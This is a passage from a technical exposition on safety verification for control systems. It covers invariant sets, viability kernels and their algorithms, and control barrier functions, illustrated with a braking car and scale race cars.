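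Another way to obtain a linear model is to add variables. For example, the system x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = −x₂ + x₁² becomes linear when x₃ = x₁² is added as a third variable, because x₃' = −2x₃. Such variables are called *Koopman* coordinates. They can make a system without inputs exactly linear, but inputs often introduce new nonlinear terms. If a control u is added to x₁', the equation for x₃ gains the nonlinear term 2x₁u. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) combines Koopman coordinates with the Hopf formula for nonlinear games. For most systems the coordinates are only approximate, so a proof needs a bound on the error, as it does with a linear envelope.

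### Systems without helpful structure

None of this recent work prevents computation from growing exponentially with dimension for nonlinear systems in general. The method of He and colleagues repairs decompositions, so it needs a system that already splits into subsystems. The 2025 bounds apply to linear games, and the Koopman approach needs coordinates in which the motion is nearly linear. A walking robot with twenty strongly coupled variables may meet none of these conditions.

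An engineer can still apply projection or a linear envelope to such a robot and get a valid bound, but its usefulness depends on how strong the artificial disturbance is relative to the real control. If the disturbance is stronger than the motors, the analysis may label every state unsafe, which is correct as an outer approximation but useless for operating the robot. Combining methods sometimes avoids this. For example, Kaynama and Oishi change the coordinates of a linear system so that its pieces have separate controls and only one piece affects the other. Their method produces a conservative safe set for a six-variable system, and it works best when some variables change much faster than others.

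Otherwise, the engineer has to either simplify the model to about five or six variables or fit V with a neural network. Simplifying moves the uncertainty from the computation to the model. A neural network can handle many more variables but provides no proof by itself.

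## Invariant sets and viability kernels

An engineer can prove that a state is safe forever without computing V by finding a suitable set of states. The set must contain the state and lie outside the failure set, and some control must be able to keep the system inside it whatever the disturbance does. A trajectory can leave the set only through its boundary, so the engineer needs to check only the states there.

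### Three kinds of invariance

A set is *positively invariant* if no trajectory that starts in it leaves. This definition suits a system whose controller is already fixed. If there is a disturbance, it must hold for every disturbance within the bounds. A set is *controlled invariant* if, from each state in it, some control keeps the system in the set forever. It is *robustly controlled invariant* if the control can do this despite any disturbance within the bounds. Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn (2012) use different terms in *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems*. They call a set strongly invariant if every input keeps the system inside, and weakly invariant, or viable, if at least one input does.

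Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, give an example that amounts to managing a warehouse. If today's stock is x, the next day's is x⁺ = x − d + u, where demand d is between 1 and 3 units and production u can be anything from 0 to 4. The stock range from 0 to 4 units is robustly controlled invariant because producing 4 − x each day keeps the next day's stock between 1 and 3. The manager must check the stock each day to do this. Uncertainty about total demand grows by 2 units a day, so no production plan fixed in advance can guarantee the range for more than two days.

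### Nagumo's theorem

Mitio Nagumo published the basic test for positive invariance in 1942, and several other mathematicians later found it independently. Suppose that a set S consists of the states where h(x) is at least 0, and that h is smooth with a non-zero gradient wherever h = 0. For a system x' = f(x), S is positively invariant exactly when

∇h·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

This inequality means that the velocity at each boundary point must point into the set or along its edge. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2021), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, warn that the test is unreliable where the gradient vanishes. For example, h = x³ describes the half-line x ≥ 0. Its gradient at x = 0 is 0, so the inequality holds there for any dynamics, including x' = −1, under which a state starting at x = 0 leaves the set at once.

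The theorem also requires each starting state to have only one trajectory. If x' = √|x| and S is the half-line x ≤ 0, the velocity at the boundary is 0 and the test succeeds. Starting from 0, one solution stays there, but x = t²/4 is also a solution, and it leaves S. Without uniqueness, the theorem guarantees only that at least one trajectory from each state in S stays in S.

A more general version covers closed sets with corners. It uses the *tangent cone* T(x), which contains every velocity w for which

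lim inf (as δ → 0⁺) of dist(x + δw, S)/δ = 0.

A velocity w belongs to the tangent cone T(x) if moving from x at velocity w for a short time δ takes the system outside S by at most a distance much smaller than δ. In the interior of S, the cone contains all velocities. At a smooth boundary point it is a half-space, and at the corner of a square it is a quarter-plane. The set S is positively invariant exactly when f(x) belongs to T(x) at every x in S.

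Blanchini and Miani apply the test to a square with corners at (±1, ±1) and the system

x₁' = −x₁ + αx₂,  x₂' = −βx₁ − x₂,

where α and β are unknown constants between 0 and 1. At the corner (1, 1), the velocity is (α − 1, −β − 1). Neither component is ever positive, so the velocity is in the cone. On the rest of the right-hand edge, x₁' = −1 + αx₂, which is also never positive. The other corners and edges work in the same way, so the square is positively invariant.

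If the system has a control and a disturbance, the condition on a smooth boundary becomes

max_u min_d ∇h·f(x, u, d) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

The left-hand side is the Hamiltonian from section 3, with h in place of V. Barrier functions, covered in the next section, extend the condition to the interior of the set.

For the car, let h = p − v²/8 when it is approaching the wall and h = p when it is moving away. Nagumo's theorem is about closed sets, so S includes the boundary p = v²/8. Under full braking, an approaching car has

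h' = −v − (v/4)(−5 + d) = (v/4)(1 − d).

This is 0 for d = 1, so the car moves along the boundary. For any smaller d, it moves into the interior. A car moving away from the wall has h' = −v, which is positive. The set is therefore robustly controlled invariant. While the car is approaching the wall on the boundary, only full braking is sure to keep it in the set. If it brakes at 3 m/s² instead, h' is −v/2 when d = 1, and the car leaves the set. In the interior, the theorem allows any control.

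### Safe states in a set that no controller can hold

A simpler rule would be to keep the car at least one second from the wall at its present speed, so p ≥ v. With h = p − v, full braking against d = 1 gives h' = −v + 4. This is negative when v exceeds 4 m/s, so the set where p ≥ v is not robustly controlled invariant.

| Speed on the boundary p = v | Can the control keep the car in the set? | Is the state safe? |
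|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 4 m/s | yes | yes |
| between 4 and 8 m/s | no | yes |
| 8 m/s or more | no | no |

A car 6 m from the wall at 6 m/s needs only 4.5 m to stop in the worst case. But after half a second of full braking against d = 1, it is 3.5 m away at 4 m/s, which breaks the one-second rule. Half a second later it is back on the boundary, 2 m away at 2 m/s, and it stops 1.5 m from the wall.

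The failed boundary test shows that no controller can enforce the rule from every state that satisfies it. The engineer therefore cannot use this set to prove these states safe, though the test does not show that they are unsafe.

### The largest set that a controller can hold

The *viability kernel* of a permitted set K is the largest subset of K in which some control can keep the state forever. A largest subset always exists because the union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. Each state in the union belongs to one of the sets, and the control for that set keeps the system inside it. The intersection of two controlled invariant sets may not be controlled invariant, since the sets may need different controls at the same state.

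When there are disturbances, the corresponding set is the *discriminating kernel*. If the one-second rule defines K, this kernel contains the states of an approaching car with p ≥ v at speeds up to 4 m/s and p ≥ v²/8 + 2 at higher speeds. At 20 m/s, maintaining the one-second rule therefore requires 52 m, compared with 50 m for only avoiding the wall.

The definition depends on whether the control is chosen before or after the disturbance is known. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) uses the discriminating kernel, for which the control can respond to the current value of the disturbance. If the control must be chosen first, the result is the *leadership kernel*. In section 3's example, x' = (u − d)² − ½, the discriminating kernel of x ≥ 0 is the whole half-line and the leadership kernel is empty. The two kernels are the same for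 separable dynamics in continuous time, such as the car's.

A state in K lies outside the viability kernel if every control eventually takes the system out of K. That is also the definition of the infinite-horizon backward reachable tube of the failure set, so the kernel is the complement of the tube. With disturbances, the tube from section 2 lets d respond to u, so its complement is the leadership kernel, or the discriminating kernel if the order makes no difference. Choi and colleagues' proof about forward tubes uses the same relation with time reversed. The kernel and the safe set can differ at the boundary because kernels are normally defined for closed permitted sets. For example, the kernel of p ≥ 0 includes cars that stop just touching the wall, which count as failures under the definition of the safe set.

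The complement of a finite-horizon tube is usually not invariant. With a 3-second horizon, a car 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s counts as safe. After one second of full braking against d = 1, it is 27 m away at 16 m/s and counts as unsafe under the same horizon.

For some systems with two state variables, an engineer can trace the boundary directly. Maggiore and colleagues study the *invariance kernel*, the largest subset of K that the system never leaves, whatever the input. They prove that its boundary consists of trajectory segments along which the input takes an extreme value, and they find these segments in a finite number of steps, without a grid. The boundary of the car's safe set has the same form because it is the trajectory of a car braking fully with d = 1.

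Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, apply viability kernels to a model with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge about renewable energy. The permitted states have carbon below one limit and output above another. They compute one kernel for the economy without intervention and another that allows policies such as lower growth. From states in the first kernel, the system stays within the limits without intervention. The other states in the second kernel need management. From some of them, management can bring the system into the first kernel and then stop, but from the others it must continue indefinitely to keep the system within the limits.

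### Computing the kernel by elimination

For a system that moves in discrete steps, the *viability kernel algorithm* starts with all permitted states and repeatedly removes those that no control can keep among the remaining ones for another step:

K₀ = K,  Kₙ₊₁ = all x in Kₙ for which some u gives f(x, u) in Kₙ.

If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the kernel. Consider a car on whole-number positions and speeds, without a disturbance:

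p⁺ = p − v,  v⁺ = v + u, with u equal to −1, 0 or 1, and p at least 1.

The best control for an approaching car is always u = −1, so the gap it needs in each round is its speed plus the gap needed at the next lower speed in the previous round. A stationary car needs a gap of 1.

| Round | Gap needed at v = 1 | at v = 2 | at v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
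| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The fourth round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. After n rounds, it has removed exactly the states from which the car must fail within n steps. For example, the state with a gap of 6 and a speed of 3 remains after two rounds, but the third removes it because the gap shrinks to 3, then 1, then 0. Every set before the last one contains the kernel and some states from which the car must eventually fail, so a program that stops early labels those states safe.

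The gap needed at speed v is 1 + v(v + 1)/2, and the algorithm takes v rounds to find it. Without a speed limit, the algorithm would never finish, because after every round the gaps at some higher speeds would still be changing.

The table needs only one number per speed because a larger gap never makes this car less safe. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) applies this shortcut to a class of systems with similar ordering properties. Its algorithm updates thresholds instead of whole sets and computes the largest robustly controlled invariant set in finitely many steps.

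### Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

Most real systems change continuously, so a program has to divide time into steps and space into a grid. Patrick Saint-Pierre developed a method for doing this in the early 1990s, and Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993) proved in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* that it converges for a wider class of dynamics.

A time step of length ρ takes the state from x to about x + ρf(x, u). Because the true trajectory can bend during the step, the algorithm treats every state within Mℓρ²/2 of this prediction as a possible successor, where M is the fastest rate at which the state can move and ℓ bounds how quickly f varies between states. The samples of any true trajectory, taken once per step, then form a trajectory of the discrete system. The algorithm therefore never eliminates a state in the true kernel, so the discrete system's kernel contains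 the true one.

The predicted state rarely coincides with a grid point, so the algorithm enlarges the region around that state until the region contains at least one. A grid point survives a round if some control gives a region that contains a surviving point, possibly the same one. The elimination must end because a bounded set contains finitely many grid points.

The result approaches the true kernel from outside because each enlargement in effect lets the control choose the most favourable rounding error at every step. Suppose the grid points are 1 m apart and the time step is 0.1 seconds. A car 1 m from the wall at 5 m/s moves 0.5 m in one step if it does not brake. The region around its new position extends 0.5 m either way, so it still contains the old grid point. The algorithm therefore treats the car as able to keep its speed and stay where it is for ever, although the real car would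 need 2.5 m to stop even without a disturbance.

The false-safe errors disappear in the limit if the grid spacing shrinks faster than the time step, but they may remain on any particular grid. The outer guarantee holds only if the enlargements are large enough. Tabbara and colleagues point out that the computed kernel of a discrete-time system may neither contain the true kernel nor lie inside it.

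Kittel and colleagues faced two more practical problems. Economic output has no upper limit, but the algorithm needs a bounded set of states. They replaced each variable x with x/(c + x), which is always below 1, and chose c to give the best resolution where they needed it. Their model also changed much faster in some states than in others, so they rescaled time differently in different places. The rescaling leaves the kernel unchanged because the kernel depends on where the system goes, not how fast.

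### An inner approximation for race cars

Liniger and Lygeros needed a kernel that errs on the safe side to steer 1:43-scale model cars, about 10 by 5 cm, around a track 37 cm wide. The planner joins 0.16-second segments of constant velocity and picks the sequence that makes the most progress. Its four state variables are the car's two position coordinates, its heading and which of 129 velocity settings it is using. The kernel restricts the planner to trajectories that the car can continue forever without leaving the track.

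Liniger and Lygeros treat the grid error as a disturbance. Suppose the car is within a distance r of a grid point, and one step can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L. The car then ends the step within Lr of the state that the grid point leads to. They therefore add a disturbance of up to Lr to the dynamics and compute the discriminating kernel. If a grid point belongs to this kernel, then from every state in the surrounding cell, some control keeps the car in the kernel's cells. The discriminating kernel lets the control depend on the disturbance, which is reasonable here because the disturbance represents the car's position within the cell, and a camera system measures that position.

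A program can test only finitely many disturbances, and the worst one may lie between the ones it tests. The modified algorithm therefore uses each tested value to represent all the values that lead to the same grid point. This requires a square grid and a finite list of controls.

They compared the controllers in simulations of 10,000 steps, or about 23 laps.

| Kernel | Grid spacing | Time to compute the kernel | Mean lap | Steps outside the track limits |
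|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 8.77 s | 10 |
| viability | 4 cm | 5 hours | 8.57 s | 0 |
| viability | 3 cm | 12 hours | 8.39 s | 3 |
| discriminating | 4 cm | 44 hours | 8.60 s | 1 |
| discriminating | 3 cm | 110 hours | 8.41 s | 6 |

Both kernels also made planning more than 40 times faster, because the planner could discard trajectories that were bound to fail early on. Without a kernel, it sometimes took 334 milliseconds to plan a 20-millisecond step.

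The inner approximation can be too conservative to use. When Liniger and Lygeros placed obstacles on the track in one difficult arrangement, the discriminating kernel was empty, partly because the planner's model does not allow the car to stop. The controller that used the ordinary viability kernel steered the car around the same obstacles.

In 200-second runs with real cars, the discriminating kernel led to 46 violations of the track limits and the viability kernel to 42. The discriminating kernel made the cars brake earlier before curves, but it did not lead to fewer violations in the simulations or the experiments, although Liniger and Lygeros describe it as safer. They attribute most of the violations on the real track to differences between the car and the model, while the guarantee covers only the grid error in the planner's simplified dynamics.

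Another way to obtain an inner approximation, similar to the one-sided bounds in section 4, is to work with whole boxes of states. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this for discrete-time systems whose dynamics combine a known model with a neural network that corrects it. A box passes the test if, under a single control, an outer approximation of all its next states lies in the current set. To avoid trying infinitely many controls, the method bounds the next state above and below by linear functions of the control u. These bounds divide the possible controls into finitely many regions. Every control in a region gives the same test result, so the algorithm tries only one per region. It sorts the boxes into those that form a controlled invariant set, those outside the largest such set, and those left undecided.

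### Polytopes for linear systems

Linear systems do not need a grid. If the permitted states, controls and disturbances each form a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat faces, then so does every non-empty set in the elimination. For x⁺ = Ax + Bu + d, a program first shrinks Kₙ to the points from which no disturbance can push the state out of Kₙ. It then adds the points from which the control can bring the state into this smaller set, and works backwards through A to find the states one step earlier. Each operation is exact, but the number of faces can grow each round.

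The elimination may still never end. Take x⁺ = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and x between −10 and 10. The control can hold any state between −1 and 1 but none outside that range. If the current set extends to b on either side, the next one extends to (b + 1)/2, which gives

10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.125, 1.5625, …

The limit is 1, but no round reaches it, and the set computed in each round includes unsafe states. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) deals with uncertain linear systems without control. Its algorithms test after each round whether the set has stopped shrinking, and they return the exact answer only if it has or if the set becomes empty.

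An engineer can avoid this problem by working outwards from a small set that is already controlled invariant. In the example, the control can hold the state at 0, so the program can start from that single point. The states that can reach 0 in one step extend to 0.5 on either side, those that can reach it in two extend to 0.75, and so on towards 1. Each of these sets is controlled invariant, so the program has a valid inner approximation whenever it stops.

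This approach can miss safe states from which the system never settles into the starting set. Recent work on robots uses VBOC, which solves optimal control problems to find points on the boundary of the set of states that can reach an equilibrium. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) uses it to obtain a conservative kernel for a multirotor aircraft. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that the set of states that can reach an equilibrium is not in general the same as the viability kernel, because viability does not require the system to converge. For example, an aeroplane that circles for ever inside its permitted airspace is viable but never comes to rest.

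In continuous time, the state might leave the permitted set and return between two checks. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) prevents this by first shrinking the permitted set inward by the greatest distance the state can move in one time step. If two successive sets in the backward computation are then identical, that set lies inside the infinite-horizon discriminating kernel.

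### Kernels compared with the value function

Mitchell and colleagues compared kernel methods with Hamilton-Jacobi methods in 2005 and found that each had advantages. Kernel methods can directly handle some discontinuous dynamics, such as a car driving from a dry road onto ice, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi theorem requires f to be continuous. Liniger and Lygeros, for example, handle jumps between velocity settings by allowing both outcomes at the dividing line. Kernel methods also handled state constraints better, because the kernel's definition includes the permitted set. This advantage has since shrunk, because Margellos and Lygeros, and later Fisac and colleagues, derived Hamilton-Jacobi equations that include state constraints. In 2005 only kernel methods had numerical schemes whose errors were guaranteed to fall on a chosen side of the true boundary.

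The value function usually locates the kernel's boundary more accurately than a kernel algorithm on the same grid. A kernel algorithm classifies each grid point as inside or outside the kernel, so it locates the boundary only to within a cell. At 18 m/s the car needs 40.5 m to stop in the worst case. With grid points 1 m apart, even a perfect kernel computation shows only that the required distance is between 40 m and 41 m. The exact values of V at those two points are −0.5 m and 0.5 m, and interpolating between them gives 40.5 m.

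V also gives the safety margin of each safe state. A kernel program can store the controls that keep each state inside the kernel, as the racing planner does, but it has none for states outside. When a real car ended up outside the kernel, the planner used the nearest viable cell, or made an emergency stop if no adjacent cell was viable. The gradient of V still identifies the best control in an unsafe state, which matters when the real disturbance is milder than the worst case.

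In both approaches, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Kernel methods need not store time as a variable, but Mitchell and colleagues found that the repeated rounds of these methods take about as much time and memory as the time steps of the Hamilton-Jacobi method.

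## Barrier functions

Nagumo's theorem tests only the boundary of a proposed set. Barrier functions extend the test to the interior. An engineer proposes a function h that is at least 0 on some set and negative on the failure set, then checks an inequality on its rate of change. If the inequality holds, the set is invariant and its states are safe. The main difficulty is finding h, but the approach appeals to people whose systems have too many variables for a grid because it doesn't require solving an equation backwards in time or knowing the largest invariant set.

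### Certificates for a fixed controller

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, applied this idea in 2004 to systems whose controller is already fixed. Their *barrier certificate* B has the opposite sign to h and must meet three conditions:

- B is at most 0 at every starting state;
- B is above 0 at every failure state;
- B never increases along a trajectory, whatever the disturbance does.

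A trajectory that starts with B at or below 0 can then never reach a failure state.

Suppose the car starts at least 60 m from the wall at no more than 20 m/s, and its autopilot brakes fully until it stops. Then B = v²/8 − p + 1 is a certificate. B is at most 50 − 60 + 1 = −9 at the start and at least 1 at the wall, and its rate of change, −(v/4)(1 − d), is never positive.

B only has to be non-increasing where B = 0. Requiring this everywhere rules out some usable functions, but it makes the search for B convex, because the average of two certificates is then also a certificate. The search therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, later extended the method to random disturbances. There, B is at least 0 everywhere, at least 1 on the failure set,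 and does not increase on average, so the probability of failure is at most the starting value of B.

### Constraining a free control

A *control barrier function* applies to a system whose control is not yet fixed, and it limits what a controller may do at each state. Requiring that h never fall would be far too strict. With h = p − v²/8 and d = 1, only full braking keeps the car's h from falling, even 500 m from the wall.

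Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, let h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0. With a disturbance included, their condition is that at every state in the set

max_u min_d ∇h·f(x, u, d) ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. In words, some u must keep h' at or above −αh for every allowed d. If the controller always picks such a u, then

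(e^{αt}h)' = e^{αt}(h' + αh) ≥ 0,

so e^{αt}h never decreases, and h(t) is at least h(0)e^{−αt}. A system that starts with h above 0 therefore keeps h above 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, the condition is the same as Nagumo's. More generally, αh can be any increasing function of h that is 0 at h = 0. The survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, notes that viability theory had already used the case α = 1.

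For the approaching car,

h' = −v − (v/4)(u + d).

The worst disturbance is d = 1, so the condition becomes

u ≤ −5 + 4αh/v.

At a distance of 60 m and a speed of 20 m/s, h is 10 m. With α = 1, u must be at most −5 + 40/20 = −3, so the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. The table shows the highest permitted u at 20 m/s for other distances and values of α.

| Distance | h | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
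|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 55 m | 5 m | −4.5 | −4 | −3 |
| 60 m | 10 m | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| 75 m | 25 m | −2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 m | 50 m | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A larger α lets the car drive normally for longer and then brake harder, but it does not change the safe set. With α = 1, the comfortable autopilot, which brakes at 3 m/s², just meets the limit at 60 m, but only for an instant. As in section 3, a second of braking at that rate against d = 1 would cut h to 0.5 m. A controller that obeys the condition throughout that second keeps h at or above 10/e, or about 3.7 m, because the limit tightens as h shrinks.

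Ames and colleagues also show that if the condition holds outside the set, where h is negative, h rises and the system returns to the set. The car cannot always meet the condition there. At 45 m and 20 m/s, h is −5 m and the formula requires u to be at most −6, which the brakes cannot deliver. Full braking would be just enough if there were no disturbance.

The condition also does not guarantee a usable controller. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) gives the example x' = u, where u can only be −1 or 1, and h = 1 − x². At every state in the set where h ≥ 0, one of the two controls keeps h from falling. But a continuous controller cannot switch between −1 and 1, so it must use one value everywhere, and the state then leaves the set. The usual theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the controller changes gradually with the state.

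### Why distance alone is not a barrier

For the car, h = p is positive exactly when the car has not hit the wall, but it is not a control barrier function. Its rate of change is h' = −v, which does not contain u. With α = 1 the condition becomes p ≥ v, and the control cannot affect whether this holds at a given moment. It fails, for example, at 5 m and 10 m/s. The *relative degree* of p is two, because u first appears in its second derivative. Most limits on position have the same problem, since motors and brakes act on speed.

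One remedy is to apply the condition twice. The 2019 survey describes a version called an *exponential* control barrier function. For the car with α = 1, the first application gives the new function h' + h = p − v, and the second requires this function not to fall too quickly. But p − v ≥ 0 is the one-second rule, which the car cannot always obey. When p = v, u must be at most −v − 1. At 20 m/s, the car would have to brake at 21 m/s² or more, which is over twice the acceleration due to gravity.

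The remedy therefore works only if the control is strong enough. In 2016 Ames and colleagues acknowledged that their construction for such functions might fail when the input has limits, and they called the design of barriers in that case an open question. The problem appears in their cruise-control example, where a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The first barrier they tried was the gap minus 1.8 times the car's own speed. In simulation the car kept its distance, but it accelerated and braked beyond typical comfort limits. They then derived barriers that include the braking limit.

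An engineer who knows a good emergency manoeuvre can use it to account for the limit when constructing h. The survey defines h(x) as the lowest value of l that occurs if the system performs the manoeuvre from x. For the car against d = 1, full braking gives p − v²/8, and braking at 3 m/s² gives p − v²/4. Both are valid barriers, but the second requires twice the distance. For most systems the lowest value has no formula, so a program has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient of h numerically, which becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

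### Searching for a polynomial

A computer can also search for h among the polynomials up to a chosen degree. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is very hard in general. Testing whether it is a sum of squares is easier, and a sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 4x + 5 is never negative because it equals (x − 2)² + 1.

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz for some symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues, where z is the vector of all products of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree. Finding such a matrix is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.

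The survey's version starts with polynomial dynamics, a polynomial l and a fixed polynomial controller. The program looks for h, positive constants a and ε, and sums of squares s₁ and s₂ that make both of these expressions sums of squares:

−h − ε + s₁l  and  h' + ah − s₂h.

Where l ≤ 0, the first expression is non-negative only if h ≤ −ε, so h is negative throughout the failure set. Where h ≥ 0, the second expression guarantees that h' ≥ −ah, which is the barrier condition with α = a.

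For the approaching car with full braking and d = 1, we can take h = p − v²/8 − 0.01, ε = 0.01, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = a. The first expression reduces to v²/8, which is a square. The second expression is 0 because h' = 0. The 0.01 in h provides the small gap that the method needs between the set and the wall.

The term s₂h multiplies two unknown polynomials, so the full problem is not convex. The usual method alternates between fixing h to solve for the other unknowns and fixing a and s₂ to improve h. The survey cites work that solved a sequence of such problems to find barriers for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

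The cost depends mainly on the size of Q. The table gives its number of rows.

| State variables | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 6 | 28 | 210 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 231 | 10,626 |

With ten variables and degree 8, Q has about half a million independent entries. Solving for them is a heavy computation, but a far smaller one than solving on a grid of 10²⁰ points. Prajna's thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, describes the approach as computationally scalable. This is fair for a fixed, low degree, but a complicated safe set may need a high degree.

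If the search finds nothing, the system may still be safe. The degree may be too low, the fixed controller may be poor, or the alternation may have stalled. Some non-negative polynomials, such as Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are not sums of squares, so the program can also reject a valid h.

### When a barrier must exist

Converse theorems give conditions under which a safe system must have a barrier function. Ames and colleagues proved one in 2016 for systems without inputs. Suppose a closed and bounded set consists of the states where h ≥ 0, and h is smooth with a nonzero gradient on the boundary. If the system never leaves the set, h satisfies the barrier condition for some increasing function α(h). They construct α from the fastest rate at which h falls among the states with h between 0 and r. This rate is finite because the set is bounded, and Nagumo's theorem ensures that h does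 not fall on the boundary, where h = 0. The 2019 survey extends the result to control systems by showing that h is a control barrier function on such a set if some control law keeps the system in it.

The set has to be bounded. In the 2016 paper's counterexample,

x₁' = −x₂/2,  x₂' = 1 − x₁³,  h = x₂ − x₁².

Here h' = x₁h + 1. On the boundary, where h = 0, h' equals 1, so the system never leaves the set. But along the curve where h = 0.1, h' decreases without limit as x₁ becomes more negative, so no function α(h) can bound it from below.

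For a set the engineer has already chosen, the barrier condition is both necessary and sufficient, which is why the survey calls it "minimally restrictive." The chosen set can still exclude safe states. The function p − v²/4 satisfies the condition, but its set excludes a car 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which can stop in time. The theorems also do not show how to find an invariant set, or that a polynomial of manageable degree describes one.

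### Barriers from the value function

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis produces a safe set, and its infinite-horizon value function V satisfies the barrier condition on that set wherever V has a gradient. Over an infinite horizon, V stops changing with time, so the equation from section 3 gives H ≥ 0. Inside the safe set, −αV ≤ 0 ≤ H, so the condition holds for every α. The car's function p − v²/8 is an example of such a V. The set defined by any valid barrier function lies inside the viability kernel.

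Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, build the decay rate into the value function itself:

B(x, t) = inf_γ sup_u min_{t ≤ s ≤ T} e^{α(s−t)} l(x(s)).

From here on, B stands for this *control barrier-value function*, which is positive at safe states. The exponential gives more weight to later moments but is always positive, so B has the same sign as V and yields the same safe set. With B(x, T) = l(x), it solves

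min{ l − B, ∂B/∂t + H(x, ∇B) + αB } = 0.

Setting α = 0 gives back V. The program solves this equation on a grid, so the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Tonkens and Herbert (2022) point out in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that a controller can safely enforce the function with a higher rate than the one used to compute it. For the car at 60 m and 20 m/s with a long horizon, different combinations of the two rates give very different limits.

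| α in the computation | α in the controller | Function value | Permitted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | only −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | −3 or lower |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | any |

In the last row, the lowest weighted distance is the present one, so the car may do anything for the moment. But at 20 m/s the function stays equal to p until the car is within about 35 cm of the boundary of the safe set, and then only full braking is allowed. Choi and colleagues present their method as less cautious than ordinary reachability control and smoother than switching to full control at the last moment. In their simulation of a point with limited acceleration, the point reached its target only at the highest of three rates (0, 0.2 and 0.5). In the car example, the smoothness depends on the rate, and the middle row is the better choice for gradual braking.

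Kinks are a further difficulty, since V often has them and the standard definition of a barrier needs a gradient everywhere. In October 2025 Hirsch and colleagues replaced the gradient with the test from section 3. A *viscosity* control barrier function is a continuous h for which every smooth φ that touches h from above satisfies

max_u ∇φ·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

at the point of contact, wherever h is positive. In one example, h = 1 − |x| and the state drifts outwards at a rate equal to its distance from 0. At x = 0.5 the control can cancel 0.42 of the drift of 0.5, so h falls at 0.08, well within the limit of 0.5 for α = 1. At the kink x = 0 the state does not move, so the test succeeds whatever the slope of φ.

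Their main theorem is that, for systems without disturbances, a non-negative continuous h is a viscosity barrier exactly when the computation of Choi and colleagues, started from h, leaves h unchanged. An equivalent condition is that some control keeps h from falling faster than α allows, up to an arbitrarily small margin. Engineers can therefore combine two viscosity barriers with the same α by taking the larger value at each point. The result is another viscosity barrier, even if it has kinks, and its set is the union of the original two.

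Hirsch and colleagues claim that no smooth barrier can certify the open unit square. This is true if the gradient of h must be nonzero on the boundary, because the boundary then cannot have corners, but their definition does not require a nonzero gradient. For a point that can move in any direction, the function (1 − x²)²(1 − y²)² inside the square, extended by 0 outside, has a continuous gradient and meets their definition of an ordinary barrier. The theorem is a stronger argument for viscosity barriers, because it applies directly to value functions, including those with kinks.

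### Repairing a barrier

Tonkens and Herbert use reachability to correct an existing barrier. Their program, RefineCBF, runs the usual backward computation but starts from the proposed h instead of l. The table shows the distance that each computation classes as sufficient for the car at 20 m/s. One computation starts from the cautious barrier p − v²/4, and another starts from p − v²/10, which mistakenly ignores the disturbance.

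| Time computed backwards | From p − v²/4 | From p − v²/10 | From l = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 40 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 82 m | 43.6 m | 18 m |
| 2 s | 68 m | 46.4 m | 32 m |
| 3 s | 58 m | 48.4 m | 42 m |
| 4 s | 52 m | 49.6 m | 48 m |
| 5 s | 50 m | 50 m | 50 m |

All three reach the true value of 50 m. The cautious barrier never classes an unsafe state as safe, so a robot could use the intermediate results while the program is running. The unsafe barrier remains unsafe until the end but improves at every step. Tonkens and Herbert prove both properties in general by showing that each new set lies within the union of the previous set and the viability kernel. The proof applies to the exact equation, but solving it on a grid adds the errors described in section 4.

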